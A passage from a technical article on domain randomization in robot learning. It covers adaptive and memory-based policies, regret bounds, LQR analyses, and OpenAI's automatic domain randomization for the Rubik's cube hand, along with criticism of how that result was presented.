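Randomization clearly mattered, since the policy trained in one world never succeeded on the real arm. The evidence that memory helped is weaker. Giving the policy eight past steps, about a third of a second, made almost no difference on the real arm. The recurrent policy beat the eight-step policy by 19 points, but that is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it. OpenAI's robot hand, described earlier, gives stronger evidence that memory helps.

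The same experiments show that a policy that adapts must still tolerate variation it cannot predict. When Peng and colleagues trained without sensor noise, real-world success fell to 25%, and with a fixed time between actions it fell to 29%. Training with fixed link masses lowered it only to 64%. Mass stays constant during an episode, so a policy can infer it and adapt. Sensor noise and the length of each time step changed from step to step, so the policy could not predict their next values from memory.

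### Estimating the parameters explicitly

Another design uses two networks. In *Preparing for the Unknown* (2017), Yu, Tan and colleagues first trained a "universal policy" that receives each world's true parameters as an input, so it can learn a different behaviour for each one. They then trained a second network to estimate those parameters from the last three states and actions. After training, the policy receives these estimates instead of the true values.

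Yu and colleagues first trained the estimator on runs in which the policy was given the true parameters. The combined system performed much worse than the policy with true parameters, because the estimator had not been trained on the movements that follow a wrong estimate. One error led to an unfamiliar movement, which led to a larger error. They then ran the policy on the estimator's own guesses, labelled those runs with the true parameters, and trained the estimator again. Within five rounds of this process, the system performed nearly as well as the policy with true parameters.

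All of these tests took place in simulation, with at most four unknown quantities, and Yu and colleagues say that estimating many parameters at once remains unsolved. Peng and colleagues also object that the designer has to decide in advance which parameters to estimate, and the real system may differ in some other way. Their recurrent network doesn't need a list of parameters at run time, although the simulator still needs one for training.

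### A teacher that knows the answer

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) kept the two networks but no longer required the true parameters. They used a 12-kilogram four-legged robot and trained the networks in two stages.

1. An encoder compresses 17 true quantities $e_t$ (payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, friction and terrain height) into 8 numbers, $z_t = \mu(e_t)$. The policy receives $z_t$ along with its sensor readings, and reinforcement learning trains encoder and policy together. This policy is the teacher.
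2. An adaptation network $\phi$ learns to predict the same 8 numbers from the last half second of states and actions, by minimizing $\|\phi(\text{history}) - z_t\|^2$. As in Yu's method, the training runs use the network's own predictions.

On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the adaptation network refreshes the encoding 10 times a second.

Different combinations of motor strength and payload can produce nearly identical movements, which limits system identification. The encoding also eases this problem. The policy doesn't need to distinguish such combinations if they call for the same action, and the first stage of training lets the encoder merge them.

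*In-Hand Object Rotation via Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a four-fingered hand that turns an object with its fingertips. The policy was trained only on simulated cylinders. The hand had no camera or touch sensors, and the policy relied on its joint positions and past commands. Both teams compared the method with alternatives trained on the same worlds.

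| Policy | Walking: success in simulation | Hand: rotation score in simulation | Real hand, heavy objects: turns in up to 30 s | Real hand, irregular objects: turns in up to 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robust behaviour, no estimate of the world | 62% | 176 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Explicit estimate of the parameters | 57% | 174 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Encoding not updated | 52% | 91 | failed | failed |
| Encoding inferred from history | 74% | 222 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
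| Teacher with the true encoding | 76% | 234 | impossible | impossible |

The walking test was deliberately hard, with parameters changing about once a second on average and some falling slightly outside the training ranges. The adaptive policy came within three points of the teacher, and the robust policy within fourteen. Explicit estimation did worse on this task than having no estimate, so relying on a poor estimate can hurt a policy.

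Kumar and colleagues did not run the robust policy on the real robot, to limit damage to it, so the hand provides the better hardware evidence. Qi and colleagues tested 20 starting grasps and six objects in each set. With heavy objects, the robust policy held the object for 72% of the time limit on average and the adaptive one for 98%, which accounts for only part of the difference in turns. The rest comes from speed, because the robust policy had to use one set of finger movements for all objects and so turned them all slowly.

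A student trained in this way has no incentive to run tests. The teacher already knows the world, so it never has a reason to play an action like T, and the student's training rewards it only for matching the teacher. If the student copies actions directly and training minimizes the squared error, as in *RAPTOR*, the ideal student outputs

$$\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,a^*(s_t, \xi) \mid h_t\,\big],$$

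where $h_t$ is the history and $a^*$ the teacher's action. This is the average of the actions that the teachers for all the still-plausible worlds would take. The student compromises at first, then moves towards one teacher's behaviour as the history rules out other worlds. Averaging is fine when the teachers' actions differ slightly, but it can go badly wrong when the midpoint between two good actions is a bad one. Walking and flying produce so much information as a by-product that deliberate tests may rarely be necessary. A recurrent policy trained directly on reward could in principle learn to run them.

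### Longer memories, 2025 and 2026

The newer controllers cover much wider ranges of worlds, including different robots. For *RAPTOR*, Eschmann and colleagues sampled 1,000 simulated drones, trained a separate teacher for each, and trained one recurrent student to copy all of them. The whole procedure took about 36 hours on a laptop. The team had first tried to train one recurrent policy by reinforcement learning alone, but saw no sign that it would converge. The student has only 2,084 weights and a memory of 16 numbers. Without retraining, it flew ten real drones weighing 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. On one small drone, it followed a fast figure of eight with an average error of 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy made for that drone.

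Liu, Pathak and Agarwal used a more resource-intensive method in *LocoFormer* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. A transformer can draw directly on any stored earlier step, so the policy doesn't have to compress its history into one small vector. Its memory covers up to 18 seconds and is kept after a fall, and training maximizes the total reward over several attempts. An early fall can therefore raise that total if it leads to better walking later.

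They tested the policy in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Long memory, no preparation | 0.96 |
| Long memory, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Short memory, but with a description of the robot's body | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) with the same training | 0.37 |
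| Specialist trained on the robot itself | 0.99 |

The recurrent network's poor score in the table shows that it failed under this training method, but doesn't establish that recurrent networks can't do the task. *RAPTOR* uses the same type of network successfully, although it controls drones, which vary less than legged robots, and trains the network by copying teachers, which is easier than reinforcement learning from scratch. Training with the long memory also took about 500 times as much computing as training a single specialist.

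Two papers from 2026 extend the approach to manipulation. *DexFormer* describes a single transformer policy that controls several kinds of robot hand, using recent history to adjust to the hand it is moving. *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation* deals with differences in the software that turns a policy's commands into motor movements, which can make one robot stiff and another soft. The method gives a vision-language-action model a record of commanded and achieved movements under the current software. On types of motor software absent from training, this raised the real-world success rate by 35 percentage points over a version trained on the same kind of artificially varied data without the record.

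### Do these policies really identify their world?

A policy that performs well hasn't necessarily identified its world, since a well-chosen compromise might perform just as well. One direct check is *probing*, which means training a simple model to predict a physical quantity from the network's memory. Eschmann and colleagues used a linear formula to predict each drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the student's 16 memory values. On runs held out from fitting, the formula explained about 95% of the variation between drones ($R^2 = 0.949$). The prediction reached roughly the right range quickly and kept improving during the flight. Nobody had trained the network to represent this ratio. However, the drones were the same 1,000 the student had trained on, and a probe can show that the information is present without showing that the policy uses it.

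Blocking the information is a better test of whether the policy uses it, and two such tests show that the policies act on their estimates. When Qi and colleagues froze the hand's encoding after the first time step, the rotation score fell from 222 to 91, well below the robust policy's 176. In Yu's experiments, a one-legged hopper did worse crossing a stretch of track with different friction when its friction input stayed at the old value.

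Researchers have tested the same thing on real robots by changing the world partway through an episode. Kumar and colleagues covered their robot's feet in plastic and sent it across an oily sheet, which it crossed in 90% of runs. In the run they analysed, two of the eight encoding values shifted when the feet began to slip and stayed shifted after the gait had recovered, which suggests that these values reflected the slippery floor and not just the stumble. Qi and colleagues swapped the object in their robot's hand every 30 seconds. One encoding value followed the object's diameter and another its mass, although objects had never changed mid-episode during training. A short history window helps with these swaps because evidence about the old object drops out within seconds.

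Some changes in behaviour are too large to be a compromise between worlds. When Liu and colleagues locked the wheels of a rolling four-legged robot, it began to walk, and when they unlocked the wheels, it rolled again. After they shortened its legs, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds before it found a wide thigh swing that moved it forward. No success rates were reported for these demonstrations, so they show that such adaptation can happen but not how often.

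A policy can adapt to the world it is in without recovering that world's true parameters. Yu and colleagues tested a policy that moves a cart to swing up a pole, using poles longer and heavier than any in training. The policy did better with estimated parameters than with the true ones. True values outside the training range are unfamiliar inputs to the policy, while the estimator can supply whichever familiar values produce useful behaviour at each moment, even if they are inaccurate.

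### Where adaptation fails

In some worlds, a policy can fail before it has time to work out which one it is in. Liu and colleagues had a robot try to walk upright on two legs with no ankle motors. It fell on its first attempt because it had to balance before it had learned anything about its body. By the third attempt, it walked stably, using its memory of the falls. Learning by falling is acceptable for a small robot on a padded floor, but not for a robot that a single fall would wreck.

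Other worlds look identical to the policy until it's too late. A robot walking gently gets the same readings on moderate-friction and high-friction floors because its feet don't slip on either. The difference appears only when it turns sharply. The sensors also limit what a policy can infer. Kumar's robot had no camera and sometimes fell on stairs, and most of the real hand's failures came from fingertips touching the object in the wrong place, which the hand could not detect.

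A policy with memory can also fail in a way a memoryless policy can't, because a faulty sensor can corrupt its inference about which world it is in. The *RAPTOR* student relies heavily on changes in velocity to judge how strongly its motors respond. On some real drones the velocity readings arrived late, and the drones bobbed slowly up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and found that such delays hurt transfer more than errors in the drone's physical parameters did.

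Adaptation also weakens outside the training range. *RAPTOR*'s training drones had thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5. On a simulated drone with a ratio of about 12, the policy stayed in control but made large errors in height. When the team capped that drone's thrust at a ratio of 5, it flew very accurately. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) offers the general explanation that history-based policies learn correlations between past movements and hidden parameters without learning to predict how the system will respond. This matters less inside the training range, where a reliable correlation is enough to choose the right action, but the correlation may not hold outside it.

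Some researchers therefore collect a little data on the real machine. *FADA* (2026) addresses humanoid policies that do not transfer reliably without further training. It records a few runs on the target robot and uses them to update only the part of the controller that turns planned movements into motor commands.

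## When can randomized training be proved to work?

Hardware trials show that randomized training can transfer, but not what its success depends on. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) proved limits on how much a policy trained this way can lose in the real world. Its guarantees need strong assumptions, several of which fail for real robots. Results from 2025 and 2026 cover a much narrower class of systems, but some also prove that training finds the best controller.

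### Why a good average limits the loss in any one world

Chen and colleagues model the simulator as a set of $M$ worlds that differ only in their transition probabilities. The real world is an unknown member of this set. An episode lasts $H$ steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, so a policy's regret is at most $H$. Training samples each world with probability $1/M$ and produces $\pi_{DR}$, the memory policy with the highest average return. The theorems bound the regret of $\pi_{DR}$ in the real world. We write $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, m)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in world $m$.

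$\pi_{DR}$ is hard to analyze because we know only that no other policy has a higher average return. The central lemma uses this fact to show that if some policy $\hat\pi$ has regret of at most $C$ in every world, then $\pi_{DR}$ has regret of at most $MC$ in each world.

The proof is short. The specialist's return in each world is a fixed number, so the policy with the highest average return also has the lowest average regret. Therefore

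$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi_{DR}, m) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi, m) \;\le\; C,$$

and the regrets of $\pi_{DR}$ add up to at most $MC$. None of them is negative, because no policy can beat a specialist in its own world. So no single regret can be larger than the whole sum. With three worlds and $C = 10$, for example, $\pi_{DR}$ could have regrets of 0, 0 and 30.

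Losses can concentrate in one world in this way. In an example adapted from Chen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 1 in one world and less than 0.25 in every other. Suppose there are 405 worlds and 100 steps. In the rare world, always taking the risky action would add 50 to the total reward, but the chance of being there is 1 in 405, so looking for that world adds at most 0.12 on average. Trying the risky action once loses more than 0.25 in every other world. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries it, and its regret in the rare world is 50. A policy that tries the risky action once, and keeps taking it only if the reward is 1, would lose less than 0.5 in every world.

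### How regret grows with time

To use the lemma, Chen and colleagues had to construct a policy with low regret in every world. They did this first for worlds that a policy can tell apart. For any two of these worlds, there is a state and an action for which the probabilities of the next states differ by at least $\delta$ in total.

The constructed policy takes two candidate worlds and goes to the state where their predictions differ most. It tries the relevant action many times and discards the world that fits the results worse. (The fastest way to that state may depend on the world, so the policy tries each world's best route in turn.) After at most $M - 1$ comparisons, one candidate is left, and the policy behaves like that world's specialist for the rest of the episode. With the lemma's factor of $M$, this gives

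$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\, \log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right).$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, and the *diameter* $D$ is the longest average time it takes to get from one state to another by the best route. The bound is polylogarithmic in $H$, so it grows only as a power of $\log H$. For example, when an episode lengthens from a thousand steps to a million, $\log^3 H$ becomes eight times larger.

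If some worlds are nearly identical, the policy may never find out which one it is in. For this case the constructed policy is optimistic. It assumes that it is in the most rewarding world it hasn't yet ruled out, and acts as that world's specialist. If events match that world's predictions, the policy earns about as much as the real specialist would, or more. If they differ by more than chance allows, it discards that world and moves to the next most rewarding one. Its regret is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and the lemma then gives, for any finite set of worlds,

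$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right).$$

Apart from the logarithm, this limit grows as $\sqrt{H}$. When an episode becomes four times longer, the limit on total regret roughly doubles, so the limit on regret per step roughly halves.

In general, no method can make regret grow more slowly than $\sqrt{H}$. Chen and colleagues show that for any memory policy, there is a set of $M$ worlds, one of them the real world, for which the policy's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$. The $\sqrt{H}$ arises even with two actions whose average rewards differ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Telling them apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries, and each wrong try loses $\varepsilon$, so a policy that learns loses about $1/\varepsilon$. A policy that never learns loses at most $\varepsilon H$. The hardest case is $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{H}$, where both losses equal $\sqrt{H}$.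 In an episode of 10,000 steps, this is a difference of 0.01 per step and a loss of roughly 100 points.

The upper and lower limits agree on how regret grows with $H$, but not with $M$ or $D$. This gap matters because the upper limit is far too loose to give a useful number for a robot. Suppose there are 100 worlds ($M = 100$) and any state is within 10 steps of any other ($D = 10$). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the upper limit $D\sqrt{M^3H}$ falls below $H$, the most any policy can lose, only after $D^2M^3$ = 100 million steps, or 23 days at 50 actions a second.

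### Continuous ranges

Engineers usually draw friction, mass and other settings from continuous ranges, so the chance of drawing exactly the real values is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore replace $1/M$ with $\nu_\varepsilon$, the probability of drawing a world within distance $\varepsilon$ of the real one. They also assume that the policy's return changes smoothly near the real world, by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The limit becomes

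$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_{DR}) = O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H \mathcal{N})}}{\nu_\varepsilon} + L\varepsilon\right),$$

where $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how varied the transition models in the set are.

Randomizing many settings over wide ranges puts very little probability near the real world. With ten independent settings and a neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each range, $\nu_\varepsilon$ is one in ten billion, so the limit is useless. $\nu_\varepsilon$ is larger if only a few settings matter, because a setting that hardly affects the return can vary over its whole range without taking a world out of the neighbourhood.

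Chen and colleagues apply the smoothness condition only to the return of $\pi_{DR}$, but for the guarantee to hold, the specialist's return must also change little near the real world. In the example with the safe and risky actions, $\pi_{DR}$ earns the same return in every world, so it meets their condition, but it still loses half the available reward in the rare world.

### Which assumptions fail for real robots

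The real world is never exactly in the set, because every simulator leaves something out, such as the robot hand's tendons.

The theorems also require the diameter $D$ to be finite, so that the policy can undo its mistakes. Chen and colleagues show why with an example that amounts to choosing among $M$ doors. In each world, a different door leads to a reward of 1 at every step, and the other doors lead to no reward. The policy can't go back, and nothing beforehand shows which door is right, so better training can't help. With ten worlds, any policy loses about 90% of the reward on average, so its regret grows in proportion to $H$.

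Whether a real robot meets this condition depends on the task. Chen and colleagues point out that a mechanical arm can quickly move back from a wrong position. But the pendulum controller that broke a plastic wheel within two seconds could not use what it had learned. A person can partly restore the condition by standing a fallen robot up again, if the fall did no damage and the policy remembers the fall.

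Training would also have to find the true optimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The lemma's proof shows that if training finds a policy whose average return is $\eta$ below the best possible, the regret in one world can be as high as $M(C + \eta)$. So a policy may be almost optimal on average across the simulated worlds and still do poorly in the one world that matters.

Memory is the assumption designers can most easily meet. Without it, regret can grow in proportion to $H$, as in the two-world example, where a memoryless policy lost half the reward however long the episode lasted. But this is a worst case. The bicycle robot rode well without memory, presumably because similar actions suited most of its training worlds. Real policies with memory also receive less information than the theorem assumes. Chen and colleagues give the policy the complete state and the history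 of the whole episode, whereas the walking robot's adaptation network received only half a second of history.

### Randomizing around an estimate

Control engineers often test new methods on the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR, because they can solve it exactly when they know the system. The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and it changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t, \qquad u_t = K x_t,$$

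where $u_t$ is the command, $w_t$ is random noise and the matrix $K$ is the controller. The cost is the long-run average of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, which penalizes distance from the target and effort. The controller has no memory, so it can't identify the system while running. Everything it gains from data comes from experiments made beforehand.

*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares how many such experiments three design methods need. All three first use $N$ recorded runs to estimate $A$ and $B$ and to construct a region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values.

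- Trusting the estimate (*certainty equivalence*) means choosing the best controller for the estimated system.
- Domain randomization means choosing the controller with the lowest average cost over systems drawn evenly from the region.
- Worst-case design here means choosing the controller whose largest regret over the region is smallest. Engineers more often minimize the largest cost, but regret made the analysis simpler.

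With plenty of data, the extra cost compared with the best controller for the true system shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for all three. For the first two methods, the main term in the proved limit is a constant times

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Gamma F^{-1}),$$

where $F$ measures how much one run reveals about each unknown number and $\Gamma$ measures how much errors in those numbers raise the cost. Earlier work had shown that no method can do better than this, apart from the constant. For worst-case design the term is $d\,\|\Gamma F^{-1}\|/N$, with $d$ for the number of unknowns. This counts every unknown as if it were as harmful as the worst one. If four unknowns contribute 10, 1, 1 and 1, the first expression gives 13 and the second gives 40. Fujinami and colleagues believe that worst-case design really is less efficient, but they have proved only an upper limit for it.

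Randomization matches the other efficient method because its region shrinks as data accumulate. The proof contains an extra term proportional to the variance of the randomization distribution, and that variance also falls as $1/N$. If an engineer kept the same wide range as data accumulated, this term would stay constant.

When data are scarce, a controller designed for the estimated system can fail to stabilize the real one. Fujinami and colleagues give an example with a single state, in which $A = 1.05$, $B = 1$ and control effort is heavily penalized. If $A$ is estimated as 1.01, an error of only 0.04, the best controller for the estimated system is $K = -0.0424$. The real state is then multiplied by $1.05 - 0.0424 = 1.0076$ at each step, so it doubles about every 92 steps and the long-run cost is infinite.

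Randomization prevents this failure if the range is wide enough. Suppose the engineer draws $A$ evenly between 0.95 and 1.07. A controller that fails to stabilize the system for part of this range has an infinite average cost, so $K$ has to be below $-0.07$. The real state then shrinks by at least 2% at each step.

In simulations of a system with three states, randomization and worst-case design both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than trusting the estimate. With more experiments, randomization improved faster than worst-case design and eventually matched the method that trusts the estimate. It also beat that method on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce. Fujinami and colleagues could prove the low-data advantage only for worst-case design. Their proof requires more experiments for randomization than for trusting the estimate, because they can't rule out that a controller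 with a good average over a wide region does very badly near the true system. The same problem produces the factor of $M$ in Chen's lemma.

Worst-case design is also much harder to compute, even for linear systems, while ordinary gradient methods can handle randomization. The analysis of all three methods assumes the real system is linear, so it doesn't test randomization against effects the model leaves out.

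### When training finds the best controller

Policy gradient methods, like the training loop described earlier, follow the gradient step by step, so they could get stuck at a controller that is only better than its neighbours. For a single linear system this can't happen, because the cost satisfies an inequality called *gradient dominance*:

$$J(K) - J(K^*) \le c\,\|\nabla J(K)\|^2.$$

Here $J$ is the cost and $K^*$ is the best controller. Where the gradient is zero, the left side must be zero too, so the method can stop only at the optimum. An average over several systems needn't have this property, just as the average of two curves with one valley each can have two valleys.

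*Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy gradient reaches the best controller for a fixed sample of systems. The proof requires the systems to be very similar and the initial controller to stabilize all of them, with an average cost at most eight times the lowest possible.

The second condition is easy to remove. The method can start with no control and a discount on future costs strong enough to make even unstable systems manageable. It then improves the controller, weakens the discount a little and repeats until no discount is left. Fujinami and colleagues proved that this also reaches the best controller if the systems are similar enough.

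The similarity condition is very strict. For a system with two states, the proof allows the matrices to differ by at most about 0.00000004. In the paper's pendulum tests, mass and length varied by 25% in either direction, which changes one entry of $A$ by about 0.05, more than a million times the limit. Policy gradient still worked in these tests, and the team found no case in which differences between systems stopped it, except when no single controller could stabilize them all. They also report that a randomized controller kept a real pendulum upright more often than one based on rough estimates.

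Training on a fixed sample of systems adds another error, because the best controller for the sample isn't the best for the whole distribution. The proved upper bound on this error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of systems sampled, so halving the bound takes four times as many systems. The bicycle robot trained on a fixed sample, but the robot hand did not.

Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026), in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, analysed the version that draws new systems at every gradient step. They proved that, with high probability, it gets within any chosen distance of the lowest average cost if each step uses enough systems. The proof doesn't guarantee progress beyond that distance, and they call their similarity conditions very restrictive. They also ran 1,000 independent simulated trials of balancing a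 pole on a cart, with pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Drawing eight new systems at each step gave better and more consistent controllers than reusing the same eight, but took 22% longer (40.5 seconds instead of 33.1).

Policy iteration takes larger and better-aimed steps. In the version from *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, 2026), each round calculates how the current controller performs on every sampled system, then solves one linear equation for an improved controller. Moving all the way to the new controller could make some systems unstable, so the method moves only part of the way. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie proved that a small enough step keeps every sampled system stable and, if the cost is smooth, lowers the average cost each time.

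Under those conditions the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, but that point may not be the best controller. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie have to assume gradient dominance to prove that it is, and that the excess cost shrinks by at least a fixed fraction per round. In a test with 50 simulated pendulums, policy iteration moved almost straight to the best controller from one starting point. From another, close to the edge of instability, it first moved away from the edge and then turned towards the best controller.

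## How are the ranges of the randomization chosen?

The proofs above take the randomization distribution as given, but in practice an engineer has to choose it without knowing the real system's exact parameters. If the ranges are too narrow, the real friction or delay may lie outside them. If they are too wide, the policy learns slowly, becomes overcautious or learns nothing useful, and some of the simulated environments may be ones where no policy can succeed. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink et al., 2023) gives the example of a cart that has to hold its position on a slope. If its motor can push with a force of at most half the cart's weight, the cart can't hold its position on a slope steeper than 30 degrees.

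### Setting the ranges by hand

Engineers usually centre each range on a measured value and guess the width from datasheets and experience. Then they train a policy, run it on the robot and adjust the ranges based on how the policy fails, as the bicycle robot's team still did in 2026.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues point out in *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) that when transfer fails, it is often unclear which range was wrong. Ranges tuned by hand can also become outdated when the robot changes. In 2018, OpenAI's policy for a robot hand averaged 18.8 successes with a block. When Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues reran the same policy on a modified hand for *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), it averaged only 4.0.

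### Automatic domain randomization

Akkaya and colleagues wanted the same hand to solve a Rubik's cube, which is much harder to simulate than a block. They let the training program set the ranges itself, starting from a single world and widening each range as the policy improved. They called this *automatic domain randomization*. (Its abbreviation, ADR, can also stand for active or adaptive domain randomization.) It works as follows:

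1. Every range starts with zero width at the calibrated value.
2. In about half of the episodes, the program draws every parameter from its current range, and the policy trains as usual.
3. In the other half, the program picks one parameter and one end of its range at random. It fixes the parameter at that boundary, draws the others as usual, and counts the policy's successes. The policy trains on these episodes too.
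4. When a boundary has 240 results, the program averages them. If the average is at least 20 successes, the boundary moves outwards by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, the boundary moves inwards by 0.02. Otherwise it stays put. The program then clears the results and starts collecting again.

For example, the edge of the cube in the simulator is $5.7 \times e^{0.15\lambda}$ centimetres, where $\lambda$ is the number the program adjusts. Suppose the upper boundary is at $\lambda = 0.50$, which gives a cube of 6.14 cm. Over 240 episodes with cubes of exactly that size, the hand averages 23 successes, which is above 20, so the boundary moves to 0.52, or 6.16 cm. An average of 14 would have left the boundary where it was, and an average of 8 would have moved it back to 0.48, or 6.13 cm.

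By the end of training, the range was 4.9 to 6.6 cm. At 0.02 per step, the upper boundary took about 50 outward moves to reach 6.6 cm, which required roughly 12,000 test episodes for one end of one range.

The program adjusts each boundary separately, so a range can stop growing in one direction and continue in the other. To measure the overall breadth, Akkaya and colleagues used the entropy per parameter,

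$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L),$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the ends of range $i$. The tables below give $e^H$, which is the geometric mean of the widths, in the same units as $\lambda$.

### Did broader ranges improve transfer?

The team first tested the method on the block from 2018. The score is again the number of consecutive successes, up to 50, with ten real trials per policy.

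| Ranges | Typical width | Mean in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, 13.8 days of training | at most 0.71 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, after 0.6 days | 0.41 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, after 4.4 days | 0.87 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Automatic, after 13.8 days | 1.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, long run (XL) | 1.36 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
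| Automatic, largest run (XXL) | 1.48 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

Transfer improved as the ranges widened, but the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer, so the table can't separate the two effects. The fairest comparison is between the two policies that trained for 13.8 days with the same settings. The policy with automatic ranges averaged 13.3 on the real hand, and the one with manually set ranges averaged 2.7, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors.

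However, those manually set ranges dated from 2018, and nobody had retuned them for the modified hand. They had produced an average of 18.8 when first tuned. Only the largest automatic run beat that, by about 1.6 standard errors with ten trials each. The study therefore gives good evidence that automatic ranges save months of retuning, but weaker evidence that they beat well-tuned ones.

Widening the ranges gradually also sped up learning. In simulation, the team trained new policies with the ranges fixed from the start at widths the automatic run had reached. All of them learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew, and those with the widest ranges learned the slowest.

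The program also set the ranges for lighting, colours and camera position when training the network that locates the cube. This reduced the average orientation error on real images only slightly, from 7.8 degrees with hand-set ranges to 7.5. A network trained without any visual randomization had an average error of 129 degrees.

### Solving the cube

Kociemba's solver, an existing program, computes the moves that solve the puzzle. The policy only controls the hand, which carries out the moves by flipping the whole cube or turning its top face by 90 degrees.

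In the real trials, the hand scrambled a solved cube, which is about as hard as solving a scrambled one. Every trial used the same random scramble of 26 face rotations and 17 flips. Completing all 43 moves counted as a full solve, and completing 22, which included 15 rotations, counted as half.

| Ranges | How the face angles were measured | Typical width | Mean moves | Half | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
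| Set by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | at most 0.57 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0.92 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic, months (XL) | Sensors in the cube | 1.60 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic, months (XXL) | Sensors in the cube | 1.61 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Automatic, months (XXL) | Cameras | 1.61 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy succeeded in 60% of trials on a scramble needing 15 rotations and in 20% on one needing 26. These percentages come from ten trials, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 26% to 88% and 3% to 56%. Two of the six half-solves ended at exactly 22 moves, and one trial stopped at 42, one move short of a full solve. Very few cube positions need 26 rotations, so the 20% is close to a worst case.

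Two weeks of training with automatic ranges wasn't enough for a policy to complete half the scramble. The two more successful policies had trained for months with four times the computing power. One averaged 26.8 moves and the other 17.8, but the typical widths of their ranges were almost equal, so width doesn't explain the difference. Chance or further training might explain it.

Training for the cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. This figure covers the whole development project, during which the team changed the simulator, the network and the algorithm. A single run without those changes might need less.

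### Adaptation during an episode

Akkaya and colleagues wanted such broad ranges because they hypothesized that a network of limited size can't store a separate solution for each world if the worlds are varied enough. The network would then have to learn to identify its world during the episode.

They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials of repeated flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds each. Some of that delay could come from the cube's random starting position, so they erased the policy's memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips and left the physics unchanged. The flip after each erasure was slower, and the following ones sped up again, which suggests that the memory held useful information about the world.

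Other disturbances had similar effects. Redrawing the physical parameters mid-trial slowed the hand and made failures more likely until it readjusted. After the team locked a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. The flip times include only trials that reached 50 flips, so the speedup can't be due to difficult worlds dropping out.

As in 2018, the team also used the policy's memory to predict whether a block was larger or smaller than average. After 4.8 seconds, accuracy was 68% for the policy with the narrowest ranges, and 75%, 79% and 83% for policies with progressively wider ones. This fits the hypothesis, although the policies with wider ranges had again trained for longer.

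### Criticism of how OpenAI presented the result

OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), drew criticism as well as praise. *Cube Controversy*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the main complaints: the solver was more than a decade old and involved no learning, the cube contained sensors, and the trained hand could only manipulate the cube.

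The complaint about the solver is only partly justified, because the announcement names Kociemba's algorithm when it introduces the method, and handling the cube was always the difficult part. But the announcement's opening sentence, which says that neural networks learned to "solve the Rubik's Cube", is easy to misread.

The sensors matter more. The success rates of 60% and 20% in the announcement depended on a cube with sensors that measured its face angles. With cameras alone, the rates were 20% and 0%. The announcement mentions the sensor cube only in a list of prototypes, without linking it to the success rates.

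OpenAI's own results contradict its claim that automatic randomization removes the need for an accurate model of the real world. After the team modelled some of the simulated hand's tendons and calibrated its joints, the average number of face rotations on the real hand rose from 4.8 to 14.3 in a test with a simplified cube. Engineers also had to decide which parameters to randomize.

### Searching for informative worlds

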